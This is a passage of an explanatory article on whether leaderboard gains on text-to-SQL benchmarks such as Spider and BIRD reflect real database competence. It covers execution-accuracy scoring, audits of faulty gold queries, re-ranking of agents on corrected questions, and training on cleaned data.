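# Do leaderboard gains on text-to-SQL benchmarks show real database competence?

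## What the benchmarks ask and how answers are scored

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query that answers it from a database. SQL is the standard language for querying relational databases, which store data in tables that share columns. Companies, hospitals and public agencies keep much of their information in such databases, but most of their staff cannot write SQL. With a program that wrote it for them, they would not have to wait for an analyst. Since about 2023, nearly all such programs have used large language models, either alone or inside an agent, a system that takes the model through several steps such as picking the relevant tables, drafting a query, running it and repairing it.

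Researchers compare text-to-SQL systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with databases and reference answers. Spider (2018), BIRD (2023) and Spider 2.0 (2024) have dominated the field. Each has a public leaderboard, and the top scores have risen substantially. Whether these gains mean that systems have become better at answering real users' questions depends largely on what the benchmarks contain and how they are scored.

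### A small example

Suppose that a shop keeps two tables, `customers` and `orders`.

| customer_id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Chloe |

| order_id | customer_id | order_date |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2025-02-11 |
| 102 | 1 | 2025-06-30 |
| 103 | 2 | 2025-09-05 |
| 104 | 3 | 2024-12-20 |

The schema of this database is the list of its tables and columns, with their types and the links between them. Here the link is `customer_id`, which ties each order to a customer. A text-to-SQL system receives the schema and a question, for instance "How many customers ordered in 2025?", and has to return a query. A correct one is:

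```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

It returns 2, for Ana and Ben. A less careful system might leave out one word:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

This query counts orders, and it returns 3 because Ana ordered twice. It runs without an error, and a user who did not know the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

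For a benchmark, a human annotator writes the correct query in advance. That is the gold query, and its output is the gold result. Comparing the system's query with the gold query word by word would be unfair, since SQL usually offers several ways to reach the same answer. The main measure on the Spider and BIRD leaderboards is therefore execution accuracy, or EX: the organisers run both queries on the benchmark's database and check whether the results agree. Over N questions,

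$$EX = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

where $V_n$ is the gold result for question n, $\hat{V}_n$ is the result of the system's query, and the indicator is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The query without DISTINCT earns 0 on the shop's question. There is no partial credit.

The score depends on which rows the database contains. Without Ana's June order, both queries return 2, so the faulty one earns full credit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warned in *Spider*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, that a wrong query can return the same result as the gold query by accident. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain in *ParSEval* that a single fixed database can miss errors that appear only when the data contain duplicates or empty values.

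The definition of a match varies too. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui et al., 2023), the paper that introduced BIRD, reports that its annotators could not agree on when a query should use DISTINCT. Some wanted unique names or cities by default, others only where the question asked for "different" ones. BIRD's scoring rule therefore turns each result into a set of rows, which drops repeats and ignores order. If the shop's question were "Which customers ordered in 2025?", a list with Ana on it twice would match a list with Ana on it once. The rule makes no difference to the counting question, where answers of 3 and 2 still don't match. Because the rule ignores order, a query can pass with its rows in the wrong order even when the question asked for a particular one. Li and colleagues put such cases at under 1% of BIRD.

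Other papers sometimes describe the rule differently. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training a text-to-SQL model, compares unordered sets of rows, as BIRD's official procedure does. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), on a system that took first place on BIRD, defines the rule so that any difference in row order scores zero. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, found that implementations of EX differ in how they treat columns, row order and empty results. Their software computes BIRD's version and a strict version separately. Two EX scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same rule.

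### How researchers built the three benchmarks

Before 2018, most text-to-SQL datasets had one database each, and the same SQL query could appear in both the training and test sets with differently worded questions. Systems scored above 80% on some of these datasets, and Yu and colleagues argued that they did so by memorising query templates and choosing among them. Yu's team built Spider to address this problem. Eleven computer science students at Yale spent about 1,000 hours producing 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases in 138 subject areas. About 70 of the databases came from course material, tutorials, online files and textbooks, about 40 from published schemas that the team filled with generated data, and the remaining 90 from Wikipedia tables.

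The benchmark is split by database, so that every test database is new to the system. Including six older databases, 146 are used for training, 20 for development and 40 for testing. The team withheld the test questions for the leaderboard. TypeSQL, one of the stronger systems of the day, matched 33.0% of the gold queries when questions about the same database could appear in both the training and test sets, and 8.2% when they could not. The best system under the database split reached 12.4%.

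Spider is otherwise tidy. The same student wrote each question and its gold query while viewing the tables and their contents in a browser. The protocol ruled out vague questions, such as one about the "most popular" class at a university, and questions that need outside knowledge, even the knowledge that John manages someone who "reports to" him. The team spelled out abbreviated column names, so that `stu_id` became "student id". At first, systems did not have to work out the values in a query's conditions, such as the year 2025 in the shop's question. Yu and colleagues were open about these simplifications, which they made to isolate the problem of complex queries on new databases, and they acknowledged that real users do ask ambiguous questions.

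By 2023 the leading Spider score had reached 85.3%, but Li and colleagues thought language models could not yet serve as an interface to databases, because the databases in existing benchmarks were too small and too clean. Their benchmark, BIRD, has 12,751 questions over 95 databases, which total 33.4 GB and cover 37 professional fields. The databases average about 549,000 rows each, compared with about 2,000 in Spider. About a third come from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and about half from a research repository in Prague; the team assembled the rest from open tables. The values are often messy. For example, one database stores salaries as text with a currency sign and commas, which a query has to remove before it can take an average.

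Eleven native English speakers wrote the questions for $0.60 each. A separate group of database engineers and students, who had scored at least nine out of ten on an entrance test, wrote the SQL for $1 a query. Two of them answered each question independently. If their queries returned identical results, both queries went forward; if not, experts worked through the disagreement until they had a consensus. The experts then chose one query as the gold query. The reasoning was that two skilled people will rarely arrive at the same wrong result on a large database. That is plausible for careless mistakes, but less so for a badly worded question that both people misread in the same way.

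BIRD also supplies "evidence", a sentence of background knowledge that accompanies a question, such as that "center" in a basketball database corresponds to `pos = C`. The annotation team recorded these sentences for the gold queries that relied on them, so whoever wrote a sentence could already see the answer.

Li and colleagues published 9,428 training questions and a development set of 1,534, which anyone can use for tuning and analysis. The hidden test set has 1,789 questions over 15 databases. The team built these databases from real tabular data because they were concerned that language models had already seen the public ones during training. To get an official score, developers submit their system and the BIRD team runs it.

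Spider 2.0 has 632 problems drawn from enterprise use, according to the project page of XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains it. The databases often have more than 1,000 columns, many are on commercial cloud services such as BigQuery and Snowflake, and a solution can take over 100 lines of SQL. At release, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.1% of the tasks. Far less of Spider 2.0 is hidden than of BIRD. All the questions and gold results have been public since December 2024, though only a small number of the gold queries are, and developers can score their own systems before they submit.

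### The record of gains

The 12.4% reported on Spider in 2018 came from a rule that compared queries clause by clause. The *Spider 1.0* leaderboard lists an entry from May 2020 with an execution accuracy of 53.5%, and on 2 November 2023 MiniSeek became the first system to pass 90%. Seek AI's announcement, *MiniSeek is the first model to surpass 90% accuracy on Spider test*, reports 91.2% for execution accuracy and 81.5% for the clause-by-clause measure. The two rules differ by about ten points for the same system, so comparing 12.4% with 91.2% overstates the gain. The rise in execution accuracy alone, from 53.5% to 91.2% in three and a half years, is still steep.

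BIRD has the longer and more informative record. Its official page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, dates each entry, and the table gives some of the rising scores on the hidden test set.

| Date | System | Test EX (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Codex | 36.47 |
| Jul 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.89 |
| Nov 2023 | Dubo-SQL | 60.71 |
| Jan 2024 | MCS-SQL with GPT-4 | 65.45 |
| 14 Jul 2024 | RECAP with Gemini | 69.03 |
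| 22 Jul 2024 | Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.83 |
| Sep 2025 | Agentar-Scale-SQL | 81.67 |

In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, an AI company's account of training its own model for text-to-SQL, reported a top leaderboard score of 82%, up from just below 70% in 2024. Less than a point of that rise came after September 2025.

Part of the gain came from better language models and part from the steps developers added around them. GPT-4 alone scored 54.89% in July 2023, and six months later MCS-SQL used GPT-4 to reach 65.45%. If both used comparable versions of GPT-4, the added steps account for about ten points, and Thinking Machines notes that developers typically tune such steps to a particular benchmark. BIRD's separate Single Trained Model Track restricts them. Pourreza and Kubik (2025), in *A new top score*, reported 76.13% on that track for a version of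 Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had trained further on text-to-SQL. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google later announced 80.04% for its successor, Gemini-SQL2, compared with about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The article puts Gemini-SQL2 in first place, presumably in the single-model ranking, since Agentar-Scale-SQL had already scored higher in the overall one.

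Nearly every system scores higher on BIRD's hidden test set than on its development set, so the two scores are not directly comparable. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 46.35% on the development set and 54.89% on the test set. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which uses a smaller model, reports 59.39% and 68.03%. Its test score is higher in each of BIRD's three difficulty bands, so a larger share of simple questions in the test set cannot fully explain the gap. The paper does not explain it, because nobody outside the BIRD team can see the test answers. Cleaner test answers are one possible explanation. When the BIRD team corrected errors in the development set in September 2023, GPT-4's score on it rose to 49.15% with no change to the model. Whatever the cause, a higher test score is poor evidence that a system was not tuned to the development set.

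### Where the human score comes from

Almost every account of progress on BIRD compares leaderboard scores with a human score of 92.96%, which the leaderboard attributes to "Data Engineers + DB Students". The appendix to the BIRD paper explains how Li and colleagues obtained it. They divided the annotation work into ten batches. The first eight became the training and development sets and served as a learning period, in which experts corrected the SQL annotators' mistakes. The last two became the test set. The annotators answered these without help, and their first answers, errors included, supplied the human score. They then went through the usual double-blind procedure and discussion with experts, which produced the gold queries.

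The 92.96% figure therefore measures how often an annotator's first attempt agreed with the answer that the same group of people later settled on. The annotators had spent months writing queries to BIRD's conventions. If one of their mistakes survived the second round, it would count as correct, whereas a model's mistake would not necessarily. They also had the evidence sentences, without which the human score was 72.37%. The 92.96% figure is still a reasonable reference point for the test set, but it is a generous estimate of how a data analyst would do with an unfamiliar database and a colleague's question.

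The human benchmark applies only to the questions and gold answers on which the annotators were scored. Thinking Machines reports 92.97% for its own model and describes this as the first time an AI system has exceeded the human benchmark. However, the model was scored on a corrected version of a small subset of the development set, while the annotators were scored on the hidden test set with its original gold answers. The scores in the mid-80s that the company reports for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra also come from the corrected subset, so they aren't directly comparable with the human score either.

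### What competence would mean

For someone who wants to use a text-to-SQL system, competence would mean correctly answering the questions real users ask, on databases the system has not seen, with only the information users have. Execution accuracy measures this indirectly. It counts an answer as correct if its result matches that of an annotator's query, and the questions come from paid annotators or students rather than users. Spider's split and BIRD's private test databases test systems on unseen databases. But BIRD's evidence sentences can give systems more information than users have, because a user who could write those sentences could often nearly write the query.

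A score can also be too low, for example when a system gives a sensible answer the annotator did not think of. But it can rise in several ways without any gain in competence, and the shop's database can illustrate each one.

- The gold answer may be wrong. If the annotator forgot DISTINCT, the gold result is 3, and a system that makes the same slip gains the point while a careful one loses it. *SALUS* (2026), an automated audit, estimates an error rate of 37% in BIRD's development set.
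- The scoring rule may be lenient. In a year when no customer ordered twice, the query without DISTINCT passes.
- The model may have memorised the material. Spider's and BIRD's development questions have been online with their gold queries for years, and a language model may have read them during training, which researchers call contamination. Such a model could reproduce the right query for the shop and still fail on the shop next door.
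- The input may contain hints. Some test set-ups supply only the tables that the gold query uses (schema leakage), which would spare a system the choice between `orders` and a dozen similar tables. Others give away a condition, a stored value or a formula (value leakage): an evidence sentence might explain that "customers who ordered" refers to `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`.
- The questions may be easier than those of real users, or simply different. A shop manager is more likely to ask how many active customers there were last year. The system would then have to find out what the shop means by "active", whether a refunded order counts, and which of three tables of orders is the one that staff still update.

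## Audits of the reference answers, and what correcting them does to the rankings

Users of BIRD noticed wrong gold queries soon after its release in May 2023, and by June the team was inviting people to report them. According to the BIRD team, the clean-up that September raised ChatGPT's score from 37.22% to 42.24%, a larger gain than GPT-4's.

Outside auditors have repeatedly found errors in BIRD. In 2024 Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues found errors in 49% of the questions in its financial domain, and estimated that these made systems look up to 17.6% worse than they were. SQL experts at the company Arcwise found errors in 161 (32.3%) of the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev. The BIRD team had published Mini-Dev, a selection of 500 development questions including two duplicates, in June 2024 as "high-quality examples".

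### The Illinois audit

The most detailed audit, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, University of Illinois, 2026), examined Mini-Dev and the 121 of 547 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that had public gold queries. Spider 2.0-Snow is the version of Spider 2.0 that runs on the Snowflake cloud database.

They started with a program, SAR-Agent, which gives OpenAI's o3 model the question, any accompanying knowledge, the gold query and the schema. The model runs up to 30 test queries against the database per question, then reports whether the question is ambiguous, whether the gold query is right and how to repair it. On BIRD this cost $0.44 a question. Next, two of the authors independently checked the reasons behind every problem it reported, running their own queries and consulting outside references when a question depended on specialist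 knowledge. All four authors resolved any disagreements. Finally, they searched other questions on the same databases for the kinds of mistakes they had already seen, and added the errors Arcwise had reported.

SAR-Agent flagged 274 of the 498 Mini-Dev questions, and the authors upheld 228 of the flags. It missed 23 of the 161 errors Arcwise had found, and adding those brings the total to 251. The final count is 263, or 52.8%, so the search for repeated mistakes must have added about a dozen. For Spider 2.0-Snow, the authors upheld 70 of 79 flags and ended with 76 faulty questions out of 121, or 62.8%. Their earlier conference paper, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (Jin, Choi and colleagues), counted 80. Both counts describe Spider 2.0 before its maintainers updated the gold queries in October 2025.

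The authors sorted the errors into four types. One question can have several.

| What is wrong | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 faulty) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| The gold query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The gold query misreads the data or the schema | 152 | 44 |
| The query or the supplied knowledge gets the subject matter wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question allows several readings | 78 | 18 |

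Some of the mismatches between question and query are simple mistakes. Two BIRD questions ask for values strictly between two limits, but their gold queries use `BETWEEN`, which includes the limits. A Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather around latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function expects the longitude first, but the annotators put the latitude first, so the gold query returns the weather in north-western Ukraine.

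Misread data is the most common type of error in both benchmarks, and it is much harder to spot from the query alone. BIRD's database of Californian schools also contains rows for school districts, and a column called `rtype` distinguishes them. The annotators had labelled that column "unuseful" in the schema description, and their gold queries about schools don't use it. In a database of forum posts, one table records who wrote a post and another records who edited it. Six questions are about a post's owner, but their gold queries look up the editors.

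The ambiguous questions include seven in Spider 2.0-Snow whose gold queries strip quotation marks from the output. This requirement isn't in the questions, so a system that leaves the marks in place scores zero on all seven.

### Kindergarten and lap times

Two BIRD questions show what the auditors meant by an error, and how differently errors can affect a score.

Question 46 asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. Its evidence sentence gives the code for state special schools, `DOC = 31`, and adds that "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12". In American usage, K-12 also includes kindergarten, the year before grade 1. The gold query sorts the schools by the column `Enrollment (K-12)` and keeps the top row, so it counts kindergarten pupils. A system that tried to exclude them, as the question requires, could be marked wrong.

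The gold query also fails to filter out the rows for districts. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes how the Illinois team corrected this example in its two revised versions of Mini-Dev. For Arcwise-Plat-Full, the team rewrote the question to ask about K-12, dropped the redundant evidence and added a filter for rows that have a school name. For Arcwise-Plat-SQL, it added the filter but left the question and evidence unchanged. To get credit, a system tested on Arcwise-Plat-SQL therefore still has to treat grades 1 through 12 as including kindergarten. Following the annotators' convention is a useful skill in workplaces with unusual conventions, but it doesn't make the answer correct.

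Question 985 asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The gold query ends with `ORDER BY T1.time DESC LIMIT 1`, but the `time` column holds text. SQL compares text character by character, so a lap of "9:59.000" ranks as slower than one of "11:00.365", because 9 comes after 1. Sorting by the table's milliseconds column would have avoided this. The question also doesn't say which of the many French Grands Prix it means, or whether to return the driver's name or ID number. A system that found the right driver could therefore be marked wrong for returning the name.

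The sorting mistake did not affect the result on the original data, presumably because no relevant lap took ten minutes or more. To expose it, Jin and colleagues had to add a fictional driver with a third lap of 11:00.365 to the database. They also rewrote the question to cover every year of the race and to ask for the ID. OpenSearch-SQL, one of the agents they later tested, passed the original question but failed the corrected one.

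So 52.8% is the share of questions with any error, and the share with a wrong gold result must be lower. Some errors concern the subject matter and barely affect the scoring. For several medical questions, BIRD's evidence computes a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which can be off by one year. The auditors counted this as an error, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but a system that applies the supplied formula still matches the gold result.

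### How far to trust the count

The final count of 263 faulty questions could also be too low. The 224 Mini-Dev questions that SAR-Agent did not flag were only searched for familiar mistakes, not individually examined from scratch. The overlap with Arcwise's list gives a rough idea of how many faulty questions were missed. SAR-Agent found 228 and Arcwise found 161, with 138 in common. If the two searches had been independent, the expected total would be 228 × 161 / 138, or 266, which is close to 263. But obvious errors are easier for both to find, so 266 is a low estimate.

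Zhu and Choi had an o3 reviewer of the same kind check a sample of BIRD's training questions, and human experts examined every question in that sample. The reviewer caught only 24.5% of the errors, compared with 85.7% of those on Arcwise's list. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the lower one is a share of individual errors and the higher one a share of faulty questions. Either way, some unflagged questions probably still contain errors.

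Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) at Google came to a similar view of the benchmarks using a different method. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, they developed two ways to judge a query without a gold answer.

- In Round-Trip Critique, a language model translates the query back into an ordinary question, and a model then judges whether that question keeps the meaning of the original. The shop's query without DISTINCT would come back as something like "How many orders came in during 2025?", which is visibly not a question about customers.
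- In Synthetic Execution Consistency, a model invents a small database that fits the schema, and the method compares the answer to the question on those rows with what the query returns. An invented customer with two orders would expose the missing DISTINCT.

These methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a strong text-to-SQL system. The team also used them to audit Spider, BIRD and the 2021 benchmark KaggleDBQA. More than two-thirds of the system's apparent failures came from faulty labels.

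The two-thirds figure covers only the questions where the system and the gold query disagreed, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the labels are faulty. For example, if a system scores 76% on a benchmark and two-thirds of its failures come from annotation errors, at least 16% of the labels are wrong. The true share could be higher, because this count misses labels that are wrong in the same way as the system's answer. The verification also relies on language models, which may make the same mistakes as the system under test. The Google team runs the verifier as a separate instance of the model, with no access to the system's reasoning, to reduce that risk.

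*SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to look for differences between generated and gold queries. It was meant to catch wrong queries that pass by luck, and it caught some, but it also traced a significant portion of the disagreements to faulty gold queries or ambiguous questions. The audits use different methods and standards, and their estimates of the error rate in BIRD's public development questions run from about a third (Arcwise, and *SALUS* at 37%) to over half.

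### Re-scoring sixteen agents

To see how the errors affect a leaderboard, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's 1,534 development questions and corrected every fault they found. They changed 48, correcting the gold query in 41, the question in 19, the evidence in 17, the data in six and the schema description in one. They then ran all 16 open-source agents on the BIRD leaderboard whose results they could reproduce on both the original and corrected versions of the sample.

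Twelve of the 16 agents scored higher on the corrected questions. On average, corrections turned 16.4 of an agent's answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of about eight points. CHESS gained the most, from 62% to 81%, and moved from seventh place to a tie for first with GenaSQL, which had been sixth. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned open model, fell from 56% to 52%. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, dropped to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL went from second to 11th although its score fell only from 71% to 69%. GSR's score improved slightly, but it dropped from fourth to 13th because so many others improved more.

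Jin and colleagues measure the change in rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The ranking on the 100 questions before correction has a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the same questions after correction.

The sample is small for claims about rankings. On 100 questions, a score of 62% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38/100}$, or 4.9 points, and a score of 81% has a standard error of 3.9 points. Two or three questions can move an agent several places in the ranking. With only 16 agents, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7 around the correlation of 0.32, so the true relation could be anywhere from none to fairly strong. The interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.6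 to 0.95, so the two intervals overlap slightly.

Changes within a single agent's score are easier to judge, because the agent answered the same questions twice. The corrections changed 26 of CHESS's answers from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which is far too lopsided to be chance. For CodeS, they changed nine to right and 13 to wrong, a split that would often arise by chance. CHESS's net gain of 22 answers should have raised its score from 62% to 84%, but it reached only 81%. The missing three points must come from questions that nobody had changed, most likely because CHESS does not give the same answer on every run.

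The ranking also depends on how the corrections are made. Repairing only the gold queries by hand, and leaving the questions and evidence alone, gives a ranking that correlates at 0.59 with the one from the full corrections. Using SAR-Agent's repairs to the gold queries instead raises the correlation to 0.73. Leaving out the added database rows hardly changes the ranking (0.95). So even the corrected benchmark has no single true ranking, and which one to use depends on whether a system should be good at answering clear questions or at guessing what unclear ones mean.

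The corrections may favour systems that use OpenAI models, because the authors revised each question until they agreed with SAR-Agent, which runs on one. CHESS used GPT-4o, but so did OpenSearch-SQL, whose score fell.

Whether an agent shares the annotators' habits seems to have mattered more. Correcting the gold query alone turned CHESS's answer from wrong to right in 12 questions. In five of them, the annotators had left DISTINCT out of a count, as in the shop example, and CHESS had been marked wrong for including it. OpenSearch-SQL left it out in four questions, as the annotators had, and was wrongly marked correct.

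An agent can pick up such habits from BIRD's training questions, which came from the same annotation process. Contextual-SQL chooses among candidate queries with a model trained on the whole BIRD training set, and OpenSearch-SQL puts worked examples from training data into its prompts. Both did worse after correction, as did the fine-tuned CodeS. But OmniSQL's score went up, although it had also trained partly on BIRD's training set.

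### What a score of 82% can mean

If some gold results are wrong, a perfect system can't score 100%. Let $w$ be the share of questions whose gold result is wrong, $a$ the system's accuracy on the remaining questions, and $b$ the rate at which it returns the same wrong result as the gold query. Its score is then

$$S = a(1-w) + bw$$

A system that always gives the correct answer has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it scores $1 - w$. Any system that scores higher must match some of the annotators' mistakes.

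The value of $w$ is hard to estimate. The most direct figures are the Illinois team's counts of the gold queries it corrected, and the table applies three of these counts to the top BIRD leaderboard score of 82%. The last column gives the lowest value of $b$ that could produce that score, on the generous assumption that the system gets every other question right.

| Source of the estimate | Gold queries corrected | Perfect system's score | Wrong gold results matched, at least |
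|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Dev, questions left as written (Arcwise-Plat-SQL) | 16.1% | 83.9% | 0% |
| Mini-Dev, questions and evidence also corrected (Arcwise-Plat-Full) | 26.5% | 73.5% | 32% |
| The 100 re-scored questions, all faults corrected | 41% | 59% | 56% |

Each row treats every corrected query as a wrong result, which overstates $w$. The lap-time query would count as wrong, for example, although its sorting mistake did not change the answer. In the lower two rows the team also reworded questions, and some gold queries became wrong only once the question was clearer. OpenSearch-SQL scored 71% on the original 100 questions, so 59% was not a real limit. The first row instead understates $w$. The team corrected 80 gold queries for it but had found queries that misread the data in 152 Mini-Dev questions, and the two counts are hard to reconcile. A ceiling somewhere around 75% to 85% for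 the public questions seems a fair guess.

The larger obstacle is that all of these audits cover public questions, whereas the 82% comes from the hidden test set, which outsiders cannot audit. The same procedure produced its gold queries, so they very likely contain some errors, but they may well have fewer because the annotators wrote them last.

The scores offer some indirect evidence that the hidden test answers were cleaner than the development answers. In November 2025 the BIRD team released another revision of the development set, after five PhD researchers led a review of every question with help from industry engineers and master's students. BIRD (2025) gives no count of the changes, but it lists 16 models' scores on both the revised development set and the hidden test set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.97% and 70.43% respectively. Across all 16 models, the test score was higher by an average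 of only 1.6 points, and three models did better on the development set. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.5 points higher on the test set than on the original development set, and 5.7 points higher after that year's clean-up. The gap has narrowed as the development answers improved, as one would expect if the hidden answers had been cleaner all along. This isn't conclusive, because the comparison involves different models and the reviewers also reworded questions.

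On this evidence, the ceiling is probably higher for the hidden test set than for the original public questions, and 82% is probably below it, though by how much is unknown. A ceiling would explain why the top score hardly rose after September 2025, but so would a shortage of better systems. Either way, a lead of a point or two at the top is weak evidence of better SQL, because a system could gain the same lead by matching a few more of the annotators' mistakes.

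Scores on corrected questions also seem to depend on who corrects them. GPT-5.1 scored 64.02% on the revised development set with a simple prompt, while CHESS, with the older GPT-4o, scored 81% on the Illinois team's 100 corrected questions. CHESS's extra steps and the small sample may explain part of the difference, but the two teams probably also used different standards for their corrections.

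### Training on corrected answers

Wrong gold queries also affect systems trained on them. Zhu, Choi, Tengjun Jin and Daniel Kang, who also carried out the Illinois audit, studied this in ReViSQL. They drew about 2,500 questions at random from BIRD's training set. One expert examined each question before seeing the o3 reviewer's report, a second expert checked the proposed corrections, and others stepped in when the two disagreed. The first proposed correction failed the check in 16.2% of cases.

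The audit found at least one error in 61.1% of the questions. The gold query was wrong in 52.1%, the question in 26.2% and the evidence in 18.2%. The auditors discarded another 1.5% because the database could not answer them. One question asks about users with a tweet that got over 1,000 likes, but its gold query looks for more than 10. Another asks for the products with the largest quantities ordered, but its gold query ranks products by stock, using a column that doesn't exist in that table. In 2023, Pourreza and Rafiei had found errors in 18.2% of a subset of the training questions. The BIRD team's collection now includes a filtered training set of about 6,600 questions, down from 9,428.

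ReViSQL used the corrected questions, called BIRD-Platinum, for reinforcement learning. The model is rewarded when its query returns the same result as the gold query, so a wrong gold query rewards mistakes. Training Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on BIRD-Platinum raised its accuracy by 7.2 points on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and 5.0 on Arcwise-Plat-Full. Training it on the original BIRD set, which has almost four times as many questions, lowered its accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points. A model trained on the uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only five of the 30 problems that needed it.

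This is the best evidence that a system can learn the annotators' mistakes, and it supports the view that the agents that lost ground in the re-scoring had done so. But the same team corrected both the training and test questions, so a model could have learned the team's own conventions about ties, duplicates and missing values. The team partly answers this objection with a test on Spider 2.0, where other people wrote the gold queries. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 11.8 points higher on the SQLite questions and 14.0 points higher on the Snowflake questions when trained on BIRD-Platinum instead of the original set. The improvement therefore isn't confined to the team's own answer key, although Spider 2.0's key also has many errors.

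The best ReViSQL model was trained with a modified reward that gives less credit to queries that match the gold result only by luck and penalizes the model for not working through the evidence explicitly. It reached 93.8% on Arcwise-Plat-Full with one attempt per question. On Arcwise-Plat-SQL it reached 91.4% with one attempt and 93.0% when it wrote 16 queries and took the most common result. Thinking Machines announced this same model, so the company's post and the paper report the same result. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) credits ReViSQL with 93.2%, but that figure is for an earlier version that used a different model.

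Zhu and Choi describe 93% as human-level because it matches the 92.96% that BIRD reports for its annotators. They treat the human figure as fixed and test whether the model scores significantly below it. With 498 questions, the 95% interval around 93.0% runs from 90.4% to 94.9%, so there is no significant difference between the two, but this does not show that they are equal.

A more basic problem is that the human figure of 92.96% would change on the corrected answer key. BIRD's original gold queries would score only about 84% on Arcwise-Plat-SQL if each of the team's 80 corrections changed the result. The 92.96% measures the annotators' unaided first attempts, which would presumably score lower still. By that measure, the model is well ahead of the annotators but necessarily behind the experts who wrote the corrections, since their answers are the key. ReViSQL did not have a new group of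 analysts answer the corrected questions, which a claim of human-level accuracy would need.

Even the corrected sets contain ambiguous questions. The team reviewed the model's 64 answers still marked wrong across the two versions and judged 44 of them to be reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. "Fresno schools", for example, can mean schools in the city or in the county. Of the 20 real mistakes, 12 were missing filters, such as one to exclude rows that aren't schools. The team was judging its own model and may have been lenient. If it is right, ambiguity alone lowers a good system's score by four or five points on these sets, and they can measure little improvement beyond 93%.

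The corrected questions are more useful for checking whether systems have improved. In the re-scoring, OpenSearch-SQL with GPT-4o got 69% on the 100 fully corrected questions. With GPT-5.2, it got 88.2% on Arcwise-Plat-Full. The two question sets differ, but the 19-point gain is about four times the standard error of the smaller sample. GenaSQL improved much less, from 81% to 84.9%. Part of the rise on BIRD therefore reflects better SQL, at least on questions like BIRD's, and newer language models account for much of it.

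## Tests of the scoring rule

Even if every gold query were right, execution accuracy could misjudge a system because it compares results on a single database. It can pass a wrong query (a false match) or fail a right one (a false mismatch).

### How a wrong query passes and a right one fails

As the shop example showed, the query without DISTINCT passes when no customer has ordered twice. This is true of version A of the `orders` table below, but in version B one customer has ordered twice.

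| Version | order_id | customer_id | order_date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 201 | 1 | 2025-03-04 |
| A | 202 | 2 | 2025-05-19 |
| B | 201 | 1 | 2025-03-04 |
| B | 202 | 1 | 2025-05-19 |

On version B the correct query returns 1 and the faulty one returns 2, but on version A both return 2.

BIRD has matches like the one on version A. One question asks how many male patients with Behçet's disease, tested between 1995 and 1997, did not stay in hospital. *SpotIt* compares two queries for it. The query with DISTINCT counts patients, while the one without it counts examinations, because the examination table can hold several rows for the same patient. Both return 2 on BIRD's database. *SpotIt* calls the question ambiguous because a hospital might want to know its workload, but "how many male patients" more naturally means a count of patients.

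An extra column can cause a false mismatch. If the gold query for "Which customers ordered in 2025?" returns names, a system that returns each customer's ID next to the name scores zero, although few users would mind the ID. Under a strict version of the rule, the right names in a different order also fail, even if the question didn't ask for an order. Sometimes the gold query follows one of several reasonable readings of the question. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) describes a Spider question about car makers' names for which the gold query returns "Ford" and a system that returned "Ford Motor Company" failed.

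Looser rules can remove some of these mismatches. The toolkit by Hassanzadeh and colleagues accepts several gold queries per question, and one of its measures allows missing or extra columns. But a rule that allows extra columns can also give credit to a system that returns more than the user asked for.

### Ties

Ties often cause false mismatches. Many questions ask for the top item in a list, and gold queries often sort the rows and keep one with `LIMIT 1`. If two students share the highest score, such a query returns only one of them, and a system that returns both students gets no credit.

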